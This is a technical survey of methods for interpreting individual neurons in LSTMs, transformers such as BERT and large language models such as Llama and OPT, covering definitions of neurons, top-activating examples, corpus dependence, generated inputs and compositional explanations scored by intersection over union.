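# Methods for Analysing Individual Neurons in Language Models: LSTMs, Transformers and Large Language Models Compared

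## What neurons, explanations and scope mean

Neuron analysis is the study of single units inside neural networks that process language. Researchers want to know which inputs activate a unit and how the unit affects the network's output. Such a network turns text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output, such as a probability for every possible next word. A neuron is one number in one of those lists. Researchers can use a whole list to find out whether the network holds some information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, and can examine the neurons to find out whether a handful or thousands of them carry it. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) also reviews practical uses. Researchers have changed present-tense translations to past tense by resetting particular neurons, and on several tasks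 they have kept more than 97% of a model's performance while using fewer than 10% of its neurons as input features.

The literature covers three generations of language model. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) read text one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Pre-trained transformers such as BERT, XLNet and GPT-2 use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Large language models such as Llama are generative transformers with several billion parameters or more, though the boundary between them and the earlier transformers is conventional. Researchers carried methods from each generation to the next, and the word "neuron" came to refer to several different numbers.

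### Which number is the neuron

Sajjad and colleagues define a neuron broadly, as the output of a single dimension of any component of a network. By that definition, BERT base has 768 neurons in the output of each layer and 64 in the output of each attention head.

An LSTM keeps two vectors, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$, and updates both at every step. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, who trained LSTMs to predict text character by character, give an update equivalent to this one, without bias terms:

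$$i_t=\mathrm{sigm}(W_i[x_t;h_{t-1}]),\quad f_t=\mathrm{sigm}(W_f[x_t;h_{t-1}]),\quad o_t=\mathrm{sigm}(W_o[x_t;h_{t-1}]),\quad g_t=\tanh(W_g[x_t;h_{t-1}])$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

$$h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $[x_t;h_{t-1}]$ is the current input stacked on the previous hidden state, each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Sigm maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. In each entry, the forget gate $f$ scales the old cell value, the input gate $i$ scales the new candidate $g$, and the output gate $o$ scales what reaches the hidden state. The cell keeps its old value when $f=1$ and $i=0$, and takes the candidate value when $f=0$ and $i=1$.

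*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports a unit that works in roughly this way on phrases such as "the boy near the cars". Its input gate opens at a singular subject and is nearly shut by the next noun, while its forget gate stays high, so the cell still holds the subject's grammatical number when the verb is due. The network had two layers of 650 LSTM units each.

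An entry of the cell state $c$ and the matching entry of the hidden state $h$ both count as LSTM units, but their values can differ at the same moment. For example, a cell value of 2 with the output gate at 0 gives a hidden value of 0. Karpathy and colleagues coloured their text by $\tanh(c)$. The visualization tool *LSTMVis* (2016) lets users inspect cell states, hidden states or gates, and its developers found the cell states easier to work with.

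In a transformer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector that runs through all the layers, the residual stream $r$. Each layer adds an attention output $a$ and the output $m$ of a feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Apart from the choice of letters, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the layer like this, leaving out normalization:

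$$r^{l}=r^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l}$$

$$m^{l}=W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}(r^{l-1}+a^{l})+b_{\text{up}}\big)+b_{\text{down}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and acts on each entry separately. An MLP neuron is an entry of $\sigma(\dots)$, before the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$. An entry of $m$ is a dimension of the MLP's output, and an entry of $r$ is a dimension of the layer's output. BERT base has 768 output dimensions per layer. Llama's feed-forward block instead computes two projections of its input, applies a nonlinearity to one, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Each entry of the product is an MLP neuron.

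### Why the nonlinearity matters

In some vector spaces, the coordinate axes are no more meaningful than any other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this a non-privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition* and illustrate it with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. Suppose an embedding $x$ is multiplied by a weight matrix $W$. If we multiply $x$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and replace $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, the next step still receives $WM^{-1}Mx=Wx$. The model's outputs stay the same, but every coordinate of the embedding now means something else, so there is no reason to study coordinate 12 rather than any other direction in the space. Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream in the same class.

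The common function ReLU, an element-wise nonlinearity, replaces negative entries with zero, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the axes can therefore change the model, although some other changes, such as renumbering the neurons, do not. This makes the axes of the MLP activations a privileged basis, and features of the input are somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons as a result. The same reasoning applies to the units of an LSTM, because its gates also act on each entry separately.

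Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for privileged axes, which would exclude the 768 dimensions of a BERT layer's output. The wider definition covers more of the literature but requires stating which component a neuron belongs to each time. Under either definition, a privileged basis is a precondition for features to align with the axes, but it does not guarantee that they will.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of vector can matter. The researchers looked for circuits, small sets of units that suffice for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of subject-verb agreement sentence. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb form. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output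 dimensions. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the privileged basis explains this difference. Earlier circuit studies had used the output dimensions as their "neuron" baseline against sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that rewrite activations as a larger set of features with few active at once. Neurons therefore did poorly in those comparisons partly because the studies used the wrong vector. A better scoring method closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, and about 200 MLP neurons then reproduced the agreement behaviour almost completely.

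A smaller result on BERT supports the same conclusion. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given dimension of the last layer's output, and asked two annotators to look for a shared pattern. Both found one for 20 of 25 dimensions and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. On this test, the dimensions looked no more meaningful than random directions. The samples are small, though, and the comparison did not include MLP neurons.

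### Concepts, aims and attributes

Sajjad and colleagues define a concept loosely as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "ed", gerunds, or names of cities. One word can fall under several concepts. In their sample sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", the word "receives" has the suffix "s" and is a third-person present verb. They represent a neuron by the list of its activations over a dataset, one value per word. For a concept that applies to a whole sentence, researchers combine the values across the sentence's words or use the activation at a special marker that BERT adds to the input.

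With neurons and concepts in this form, an analyst can start from a concept and rank neurons by how closely they are associated with it, or start from a neuron and look for the concepts it represents. The analyst can also sort neurons into sets that hold similar knowledge, without starting from a concept. Sajjad and colleagues call a neuron "focused" when it alone learns a single concept, and use "group" neurons for several that represent a concept only in combination.

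Their survey compares methods on seven attributes: the scope of the interpretation, what goes in, what comes out, how well the method scales to many neurons, whether a person must interpret the result, whether the method needs labelled data, and whether it connects the interpretation to the model's predictions. Condensed, the comparison looks like this:

| Method family | Scope | Input → output | Scales | Needs a person | Needs labels | Tied to predictions |
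|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization | local | neuron → concept | low | yes | no | no |
| Corpus-based: concept search | global | neuron → concept | low to high | varies | no | no |
| Corpus-based: neuron search | global | concept → neurons | high | no | yes | no |
| Probing (trained classifiers) | global | concept → neurons | high | no | yes | no |
| Ablation | both | concept or output class → neurons | medium | no | no | yes |
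| Knowledge attribution | local | concept or output class → neurons | high | no | no | yes |
| Corpus generation | global | neuron → concept | low | yes | no | no |
| Matrix factorization | local | neurons → neurons | low | yes | no | no |
| Clustering | global | neurons → neurons | high | yes | no | no |
| Multi-model search | global | neurons → neurons | high | yes | no | no |

Corpus generation constructs artificial sentences that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Matrix factorization splits the activations for one input into a few groups of neurons. Clustering groups neurons whose activations are correlated within a model. Multi-model search finds neurons that behave alike in separately trained models.

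### Local and global

Authors define the terms in the scope column differently. Sajjad and colleagues call a method global if it gathers statistics over a set of examples to find a neuron's role, and local if it interprets the neuron in one particular example. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, use a stricter definition, in which a global explanation describes a mechanism for the entire data distribution.

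Because these definitions differ so much, the labels conflict. Sajjad and colleagues mark visualization as local, although they describe it as identifying a concept "over a set of sentences". The review *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) classes all the methods it covers up to that point as local and limited to the top few salient neurons. The survey's example of a local method is work by Dai and colleagues, who trace factual statements to individual MLP neurons. Calderon and Reichart cite the same line of work under mechanistic interpretability, which they label global, while allowing for exceptions.

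The label on a family of methods does not determine what a given result supports, so it helps to record both the inputs a study measured, which are the scope of its evidence, and the inputs its conclusion is meant to cover, which are the scope of its claim. The two can differ widely, as they do for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that, among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they described dated historical events, and in novels they described a character taking out some object. Each description holds only for its own corpus, not for English in general. Across four corpora, the neurons in the study showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore speak of dataset-level concepts, which are directions that carry a meaning only in the region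 of the model's space where one dataset's sentences fall. Many findings called "global" have evidence only for concepts of this kind.

Testing a neuron on more varied sentences can hide its role. When Lakretz and colleagues set their singular unit to zero, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between ("the boy near the cars greets") fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing. On a large mixed test set drawn from natural text, removing the same unit lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points, so a researcher using only that set would have overlooked it.

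Suppose a neuron affects the logit difference between "are" and "is", which is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". The neuron's effect is this difference with the neuron at its normal value minus the difference with the neuron ablated.

| Start of sentence | Effect on "are" minus "is" | Effect on correct minus wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The keys on the table | +2.0 | +2.0 |
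| The dogs | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| The dog | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| The key on the tables | −2.0 | +2.0 |

An effect of 2.0 multiplies the odds of one verb against the other by about 7.4, so the neuron matters a great deal in the first and last sentences. These are true local findings. However, the mean of the "are" minus "is" column is 0, so a ranking by mean effect would put this neuron at the bottom. The mean of the absolute values is (2.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 2.0) / 4 = 1.05, so a ranking by mean absolute effect would place it higher. Both means are global summaries of the same four measurements.

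The absolute mean would be the same for a neuron that shifted every sentence by 1.05 in one direction or the other. Random fluctuations also add up in an absolute mean, whereas they would cancel in a signed mean, so the result has to be compared with those for other neurons. Sometimes measuring a different quantity removes the problem. If the analyst scores the correct verb minus the wrong one, as Arora and colleagues do, all four effects become positive and the signed mean is also 1.05. This works because the correct verb for each sentence is known in advance.

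Calderon and Reichart note that many local explanations generalize to global ones, for instance by averaging an effect over a whole dataset. But the local effects cannot be recovered from the average. A reader who sees only a mean of 0 cannot identify the two sentences in which the neuron changed the odds sevenfold.

### What a neuron encodes and what the model uses

Scope concerns which inputs a finding covers. Findings also differ in the kind of relation they describe. A neuron encodes a concept when its activation carries information about that concept, and the model uses the neuron when the activation affects the output. Calderon and Reichart warn that a model may encode a property without relying on it for its predictions, and Sajjad and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. Of the families in the table, only ablation and knowledge attribution are inherently connected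 to the model's predictions.

A neuron that has learned an easily recognised linguistic concept may matter less to the task than one that tracks punctuation. Sajjad and colleagues report a 2019 comparison by Dalvi and colleagues, who ranked neurons in two ways. One ranking picked out neurons that had learned morphological and semantic concepts, while the other ignored such concepts and used no labels. Removing the top neurons in the unlabelled ranking hurt performance more. Many of these neurons tracked word position, punctuation or conjunctions.

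Evidence that a model uses a neuron, such as an attribution score, can show that the neuron contributed to a prediction without showing what the neuron represents.

To test whether a model uses a neuron, researchers intervene by setting the neuron to a chosen value and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Ablation is one kind of intervention, which replaces the neuron's value with zero, an average or its value from another input. Arora and colleagues combined evidence of encoding and use for one MLP neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An automatically generated description linked the neuron's activation to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which is a claim about encoding. They then tested use by multiplying the activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this could change the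 model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron clearly affects the answer, but the evidence covers only 50 questions of one type.

The same neuron may do something different on other text, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. In 2022 they judged that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. The 2026 work on agreement circuits found that a couple of hundred neurons can carry verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. This weakens the 2022 judgement somewhat but does not overturn it, because each of those neurons may have other functions in sentences that the test did not include.

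## Reading a neuron's role from the text that activates it

A direct way to find out what a neuron encodes is to read the text that activates it most strongly. A researcher runs a corpus through the network, records the neuron's activation on every word or sentence, and sorts the inputs by activation. The researcher then reads the top ten or twenty and names what they have in common. If most of them mention laws, for example, the researcher labels the neuron a "law" neuron.

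The procedure needs no labelled data and works with any type of network. The name a researcher gives a neuron can depend on the corpus, the number of examples, how much text they see around each one, and their judgement.

### Colouring a passage

Karpathy and colleagues used a precursor of this procedure in 2015. They trained character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel source code, then coloured passages of text by the value of a single cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Others were active inside quotation marks, comments or the conditions of "if" statements, and one became more active with deeper indentation. Sajjad and colleagues describe the first cell as tracking a word's position in the sentence, but it tracked a character's position in the line.

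The quotation cell stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters, although the training method could trace an error back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesise that such cells first learn from shorter quotations and then generalise to longer ones. A single coloured passage is enough to show that an LSTM can keep track of a quotation for that long.

That passage is still local evidence. Calling the unit a "quote detection cell" implies that it is active in quotations generally. To test this, a researcher would have to measure how often the cell is active inside and outside quotations across a whole test set. Karpathy and colleagues did collect test-set statistics for the gates. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so the matching cells kept their contents for very long periods. This finding is global, but it does not identify what those cells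 store.

### Sorting the contexts of every unit

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, made the search systematic with a method they call top K contexts. They applied it to Imaginet, a model with two gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks that read image captions word by word. One network, the textual pathway, predicts the next word of the caption. The other, the visual pathway, predicts features of the photograph that the caption describes. A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate cell state, and a unit here is one entry of its hidden state $h$:

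$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

The update gate $z$ determines how much of the old value the unit keeps and how much it takes from the new candidate $\tilde h$.

Kádár and colleagues ran held-out captions through both networks and, for each unit, ranked the words by the unit's activation at each one. They then read the unit's 20 highest-ranked contexts, each made up of the current word and either the two or the four words before it. One visual unit responded to home electronics, with contexts such as "cables on it" and "cell phone calculator and gum". One textual unit responded to a more grammatical pattern, a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving". These short contexts can leave out part of what activated the unit, because a GRU unit's value depends on every earlier word in the caption.

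Some units seemed to carry information forward. To illustrate this, Kádár and colleagues plotted a unit's activation at each word of a caption. In one caption about food, a unit was moderately active at "broccoli", dropped at "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". Its top 20 contexts all contained several food items, which supports the idea that it responds to a food accompanying another food. But the researchers plotted only captions on which the unit's activation was in its highest tenth, so the plots don't show how often two foods appear without activating the unit.

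Kádár and colleagues also analysed the whole activation range by dividing each unit's activations into 20 bins, each holding 5% of the values. They then calculated the mutual information between the bin and the context, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They did this once with the words as context and once with their grammatical relations, such as subject or object. Compared with the visual units, the textual units were more strongly associated with grammatical relations than with particular words. This finding describes the two pathways as a whole, on image captions. In the journal version, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) added a standalone language model to the comparison.

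Their omission score measures the importance of input words. It compares the network's final hidden state for a sentence $S$ with the final state after removing word $i$:

$$\text{omission}(i,S)=1-\cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\,h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

A word's score is higher the more its removal changes the direction of the final state. If removing "black" from "the black dog is running" leaves the direction unchanged, "black" scores 0. In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score in the visual pathway. Removing it changed the photograph that best matched the network's prediction from one of a pizza to one of a table of salad-like dishes.

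Each score applies to one word in one caption, but Kádár and colleagues also examined how the scores were distributed over many captions. In the visual pathway, nouns had high scores and function words had low ones, while scores in the textual pathway were more evenly spread. Word identity alone explained 48% of the variance in the visual scores and 38% in the textual ones, and adding grammatical function and position improved the prediction. Because the score uses all hidden units at once, it shows which words are influential but not which units respond to them.

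### Taking the names from parse trees

Reading twenty contexts for every unit takes a lot of work, and two people may label the same list differently. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) replaced the human reader with a parser. They considered every morpheme, word and phrase in a unit's top sentences, whereas earlier studies had often looked for a concept chosen in advance, such as the sentiment that Radford and colleagues traced to one LSTM unit in 2017.

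They studied character-level convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide a set of learned filters along the text. Some of the networks classified text and others translated it. A unit here is a channel, the output of one filter, and its activation on a sentence is the average over all positions. The method has four steps:

1. Find the ten training sentences with the highest average activation for the unit.
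2. Parse these sentences and collect every word and phrase in the parse trees, together with the morphemes of each word.
3. Repeat each candidate until it fills a text of average sentence length, such as "the ball the ball the ball", and run that text through the network.
4. Assign the unit the three candidates that produce the highest activation.

One unit in a translation model was assigned the concepts "legal", "law" and "legislative". The sentences that activated it most included "These rights are guaranteed under law", but also "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", which contains none of the three. The concepts therefore account for only some of what activates the unit.

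The repetition in the third step allows short and long candidates to be compared fairly. Na and colleagues first tried covering a candidate in its original sentence and measuring the drop in activation. This favoured long phrases, because covering "hit the ball" also covers "hit". A measure based on how often a phrase appears in the top sentences also favoured long phrases, because they are rare elsewhere in the corpus.

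To check the result, the researchers calculated a selectivity score for each unit:

$$\text{Sel}=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

Here $\mu_-$ is the unit's mean activation on training sentences without its three concepts, and the denominator is the full range of its activation over the training set. They measured $\mu_+$ on four kinds of text. Selectivity was highest for the repeated concepts, lower for single instances of the concepts and for training sentences that contained them, and lowest for random sentences.

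The score for repeated text is partly circular, because the same texts were used to select the concepts. Sajjad and colleagues also point out that these texts are often ungrammatical, so a unit may be responding to the repetition itself. The ordinary sentences provide better evidence and support a global claim about the average unit on that training data. However, units were less selective on these sentences, so a unit's label can be much less reliable in real text than in the synthetic test. In the last layer of a news classifier, the number of units assigned to a concept had a correlation of 0.73 with how often the concept occurred in the training data.

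### Generating text instead of searching for it

Na and colleagues could find only concepts that occurred in the training sentences. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to remove this limit by generating the text that activates a neuron most. Computer vision researchers already did this with images, gradually changing the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. Words cannot be changed gradually, because a word such as "horse" can only be replaced with another word.

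Poerner and colleagues first optimized the word embeddings directly. The resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, so they did not correspond to readable text. They then represented each position as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with positive weights that add up to 1. This also allowed inputs unlike anything in training, because the best mixture could be a blend of many words. The version that worked adds random noise and sharpens the mixture during the search:

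$$p_t=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\log q_t+g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The vector $q_t$ holds the word weights at position $t$, and $g_t$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The temperature $\tau$ starts high and falls slowly, which concentrates the weight on one word. At the end, the researchers take the word with the largest weight at each position.

They tested the method on a reimplementation of Imaginet. On average, the generated phrases activated the target neurons more strongly than the best phrases from the corpus, in both pathways and in both the hidden and output layers. For one visual unit, the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, while the generated phrase "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.46. Function words such as "a" and "and" rarely appeared in the phrases generated for the visual pathway, so their presence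 in the corpus phrases reflects the grammar of captions more than what the units respond to.

The best-known example is a unit for "race". Corpus search found "finish line at a horse", which produced an activation of 9.45, while the generated phrase "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" produced 13.32. Sajjad and colleagues summarize this as a "horse racing" neuron that turned out to respond to racing in general. However, the unit is in the language model's output layer, and its value is the raw score for "race" as the next word. Its role was therefore already known, and the generated phrase added information about which contexts raise that score. Because the phrase mixes horses and motorcycles, it is also not evidence that motorcycles alone would activate the unit. Measuring the activation on a phrase about motorcycles only would test this.

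Generated text thus covers inputs that a corpus lacks, but it includes phrases that people would rarely write. It also shows only the input that most activated the neuron in the search, so it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on ordinary text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a similar search on BERT that generates a single word as input. In this work, a neuron is one dimension of a feed-forward block's output.

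### Changing the corpus

Dependence on the corpus is a more serious problem when the top examples seem to give a clear answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) compared four collections: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They examined the last-layer dimensions at the special token that represents the whole sentence. The apparent meaning of neuron 221 changed from one collection to another, but an analyst with only the Quora data would have seen a consistent pattern of questions about songs and had no reason to doubt it.

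Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's sentence vectors which collection a sentence came from, so each collection occupies its own region of the model's space. The sentence that activates a neuron most in one region can be about something quite different from the sentence that activates it most in another. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations across pairs of collections, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases.

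The second cause, which explains why the examples form a pattern at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together in its 768-dimensional space. If one sentence about a song has a high value on some dimension, its neighbours probably do too, whether or not that dimension has anything to do with songs. Consistent with this, a dimension's top sentences were more often about as similar to each other as near neighbours are when they had a recognizable pattern than when they didn't.

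Unusual sentences also recur across different neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all places in these lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The patterns still changed between collections after the researchers removed these outliers. Some annotators also found patterns far more readily than others, so the results depended partly on human judgement.

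Some dimensions did carry consistent information across all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each word or symbol occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, two of which are a steady rise or fall, so chance would produce this pattern for 1.7% of pairs in one collection and for about one pair in 13 million in four independent collections. The words involved were often common, such as "can", "is" and "she".

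These trends extend over the whole activation range, so ten top sentences would probably not reveal them. High activations in one corpus are evidence about the sentences with the highest activations in that corpus. A global claim also requires that the pattern recur in other corpora and that sentences without it have low activations. This evidence is about output dimensions, not MLP neurons.

### Counting every activation

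In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied MLP neurons in OPT, a family of generative transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, instead of ranking texts by how strongly they activated it. Because OPT uses ReLU, an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero. Llama's nonlinearity rarely gives an exact zero, so a researcher would have to choose a threshold for counting a neuron as active.

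Some neurons never activated in more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia text, code, mathematics, legal documents and other material. Voita and colleagues call these neurons "dead", though some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons, which occurred only in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none, and it was the only one to apply normalization after its attention and feed-forward blocks instead of before them. Ranking sentences by activation would still return ten top examples for a dead neuron, even though its activation would be zero on all of them.

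Other neurons in the first half detected particular tokens. A neuron counted as a token detector if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each token in the group activated it at least 95% of the times the token occurred. Top examples can't be used to check either condition, because they show which tokens appear at the highest activations but not how often those tokens fail to activate the neuron or how often other tokens activate it.

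The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, most of them for variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Each layer detected at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000, because each layer mostly detected different tokens from those below it. In models with at least 13 billion parameters, many detectors appeared in the first layer. Sequences of two and three tokens gave similar results. For more than 80% of the token detectors, the neuron's output weights pointed away from the tokens it detected, which suggests these neurons help remove information about the current word as the model prepares to predict the next one.

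Positional neurons are even harder to recognize from top examples, because they respond to where a token stands and hardly at all to what it is. Voita and colleagues identified them by the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active:

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the text length of 2,048 tokens, $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is its overall share. They counted neurons that scored above 0.05 as positional. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that is active 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores 0.02, so it does not count as positional.

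In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons turned on and off at regular intervals, each shifted slightly from the next, and together they covered every position. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common positional neurons in models below 6.7 billion parameters and were absent from larger ones. The larger models relied on broader patterns, such as activity only before or after a certain position. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models depend less on exact position.

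The findings are global for the texts and models studied, and they cover only neurons with unusually simple behaviour. Most of the second half of the network contained neither dead neurons nor token detectors. Recording only whether a neuron is active also discards any meaning carried by how strongly it is active.

### Using the whole activation range

Methods usually still start from top examples, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. As a baseline, *Circuit Insights* (2025) has a language model describe a feature from 15 inputs drawn at random from the feature's 1,000 highest activations. *DUNE* (2026), which studies image networks, also starts with top examples and notes that a longer list may capture more of a unit's concepts. *NeurFlow* (2025), also on vision, lists its reliance on top examples as a limitation.

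*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning concepts to parts of a neuron's activation range. Its method, NeuronLens, calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's activation on all the training texts labelled with a concept. It then assigns the concept the range from $\mu-\tau\sigma$ to $\mu+\tau\sigma$, where the analyst chooses the width $\tau$.

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on legal texts and 5 on sports texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. With $\tau=2$, the range is 1 to 3 for legal texts and 4 to 6 for sports texts. An analyst who read only the top examples would see only sports texts and miss the legal ones. An intervention could alter the neuron only when its value is between 1 and 3, which would leave sports texts mostly unaffected. If the averages were 2 and 2.5 instead, the ranges would mostly overlap and could not separate the two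 concepts. Unlike reading top examples, the method needs labelled texts, so it cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled.

Another approach keeps human readers but changes which inputs they see. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tests explanations of vision neurons with importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and corrects for this when averaging the answers. This cut the amount of labelling about thirtyfold, and a better way of combining several people's ratings cut it about fivefold again. The estimated cost of the study fell from $108,000 to $720, which makes it more practical to check an explanation beyond a neuron's strongest examples. Text may be more expensive to rate than images because a person has to read each passage.

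## Ranking single neurons by their activation statistics

A researcher with texts labelled for a concept can score how closely each neuron's activation follows that concept and rank the neurons by score, instead of reading their top examples. The simplest score, which the Probeless method uses, is the difference between a neuron's mean activation when the concept is present and when it is absent. Other scores count how often the neuron's activation and the concept occur together, or compare how often the neuron is active in different languages. Without labels, a researcher can look for matching neurons in other models.

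None of these scores requires a trained classifier, so a researcher can compute them for every neuron after running the texts through the network once. Each score summarizes many inputs, so the findings are global for those inputs. A neuron usually has a separate value for every token in a sentence. Studies combine these values in different ways, and the choice affects which neurons rank highest.

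### Overlap with a logical formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, measure how far a neuron and a concept coincide. They first reduce each activation to a yes or no. For an input $x$, $M(x)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and $C(x)$ is 1 if the concept is present. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } M(x)=1 \text{ and } C(x)=1}{\text{number of inputs with } M(x)=1 \text{ or } C(x)=1}$$

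Suppose the neuron is active on five of ten sentences, the concept occurs in four, and both happen in three. At least one happens in 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 sentences, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. The four sentences where neither happens do not count, and adding a thousand more like them would leave the score at 0.5.

Mu and Andreas's language experiment used a network for natural language inference, which decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A bidirectional LSTM encodes the two sentences, and an MLP above it makes the decision. The neurons are the 1,024 ReLU units in the MLP's last hidden layer, not LSTM units. Each has one value per sentence pair, so no values need combining across words. The score covers 10,000 pairs, and they analysed only neurons that were active on at least 500 of them.

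The basic concepts were whether a common word or a part of speech occurs in the premise or the hypothesis, and how many words the two sentences share. A search then combined these concepts into formulas using AND, OR and NOT. At each step it extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that such a search can miss the best formula, and proposes one that always finds it.

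Many of the formulas describe shortcuts. One neuron was active mainly when "man" occurred in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and another when the two sentences shared most of their words. Scores kept rising as Mu and Andreas allowed longer formulas, even beyond 30 concepts, while in an image network they levelled off at around ten. This suggests that single labels describe the language neurons poorly. But allowing longer formulas should not lower the best score on the same pairs, because the search can still return a short one. Each extra concept is also another chance to fit the peculiarities of those pairs. Scoring the formulas on new sentence pairs would show how much of the improvement carries over.

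A high score can also be uninformative. One neuron, which Mu and Andreas list as unclear, had an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Most sentence pairs probably fit that description. If a formula is true of every pair, its IoU equals the share of pairs that activate the neuron, so a neuron active on 59% of pairs would give an IoU of 0.59 even though the formula explains nothing.

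They also measured the network's accuracy on the pairs that activated each neuron. The better a short formula described a neuron, the lower this accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of −0.60 for formulas of up to three concepts. Their explanation is that inference is too complex for simple word rules, so a neuron that follows one probably reflects an accidental pattern in the training data.

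Mu and Andreas edited sentences by hand to exploit these rules. One neuron responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis and had a positive weight towards "contradiction". The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" entails the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking". When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network predicted a contradiction, although the premise neither entails nor contradicts the new hypothesis. The formula therefore revealed a real weakness, but this is evidence from one pair. Adding "nobody" also changes the input to the whole network, so the edit does not prove that this neuron alone caused the error.

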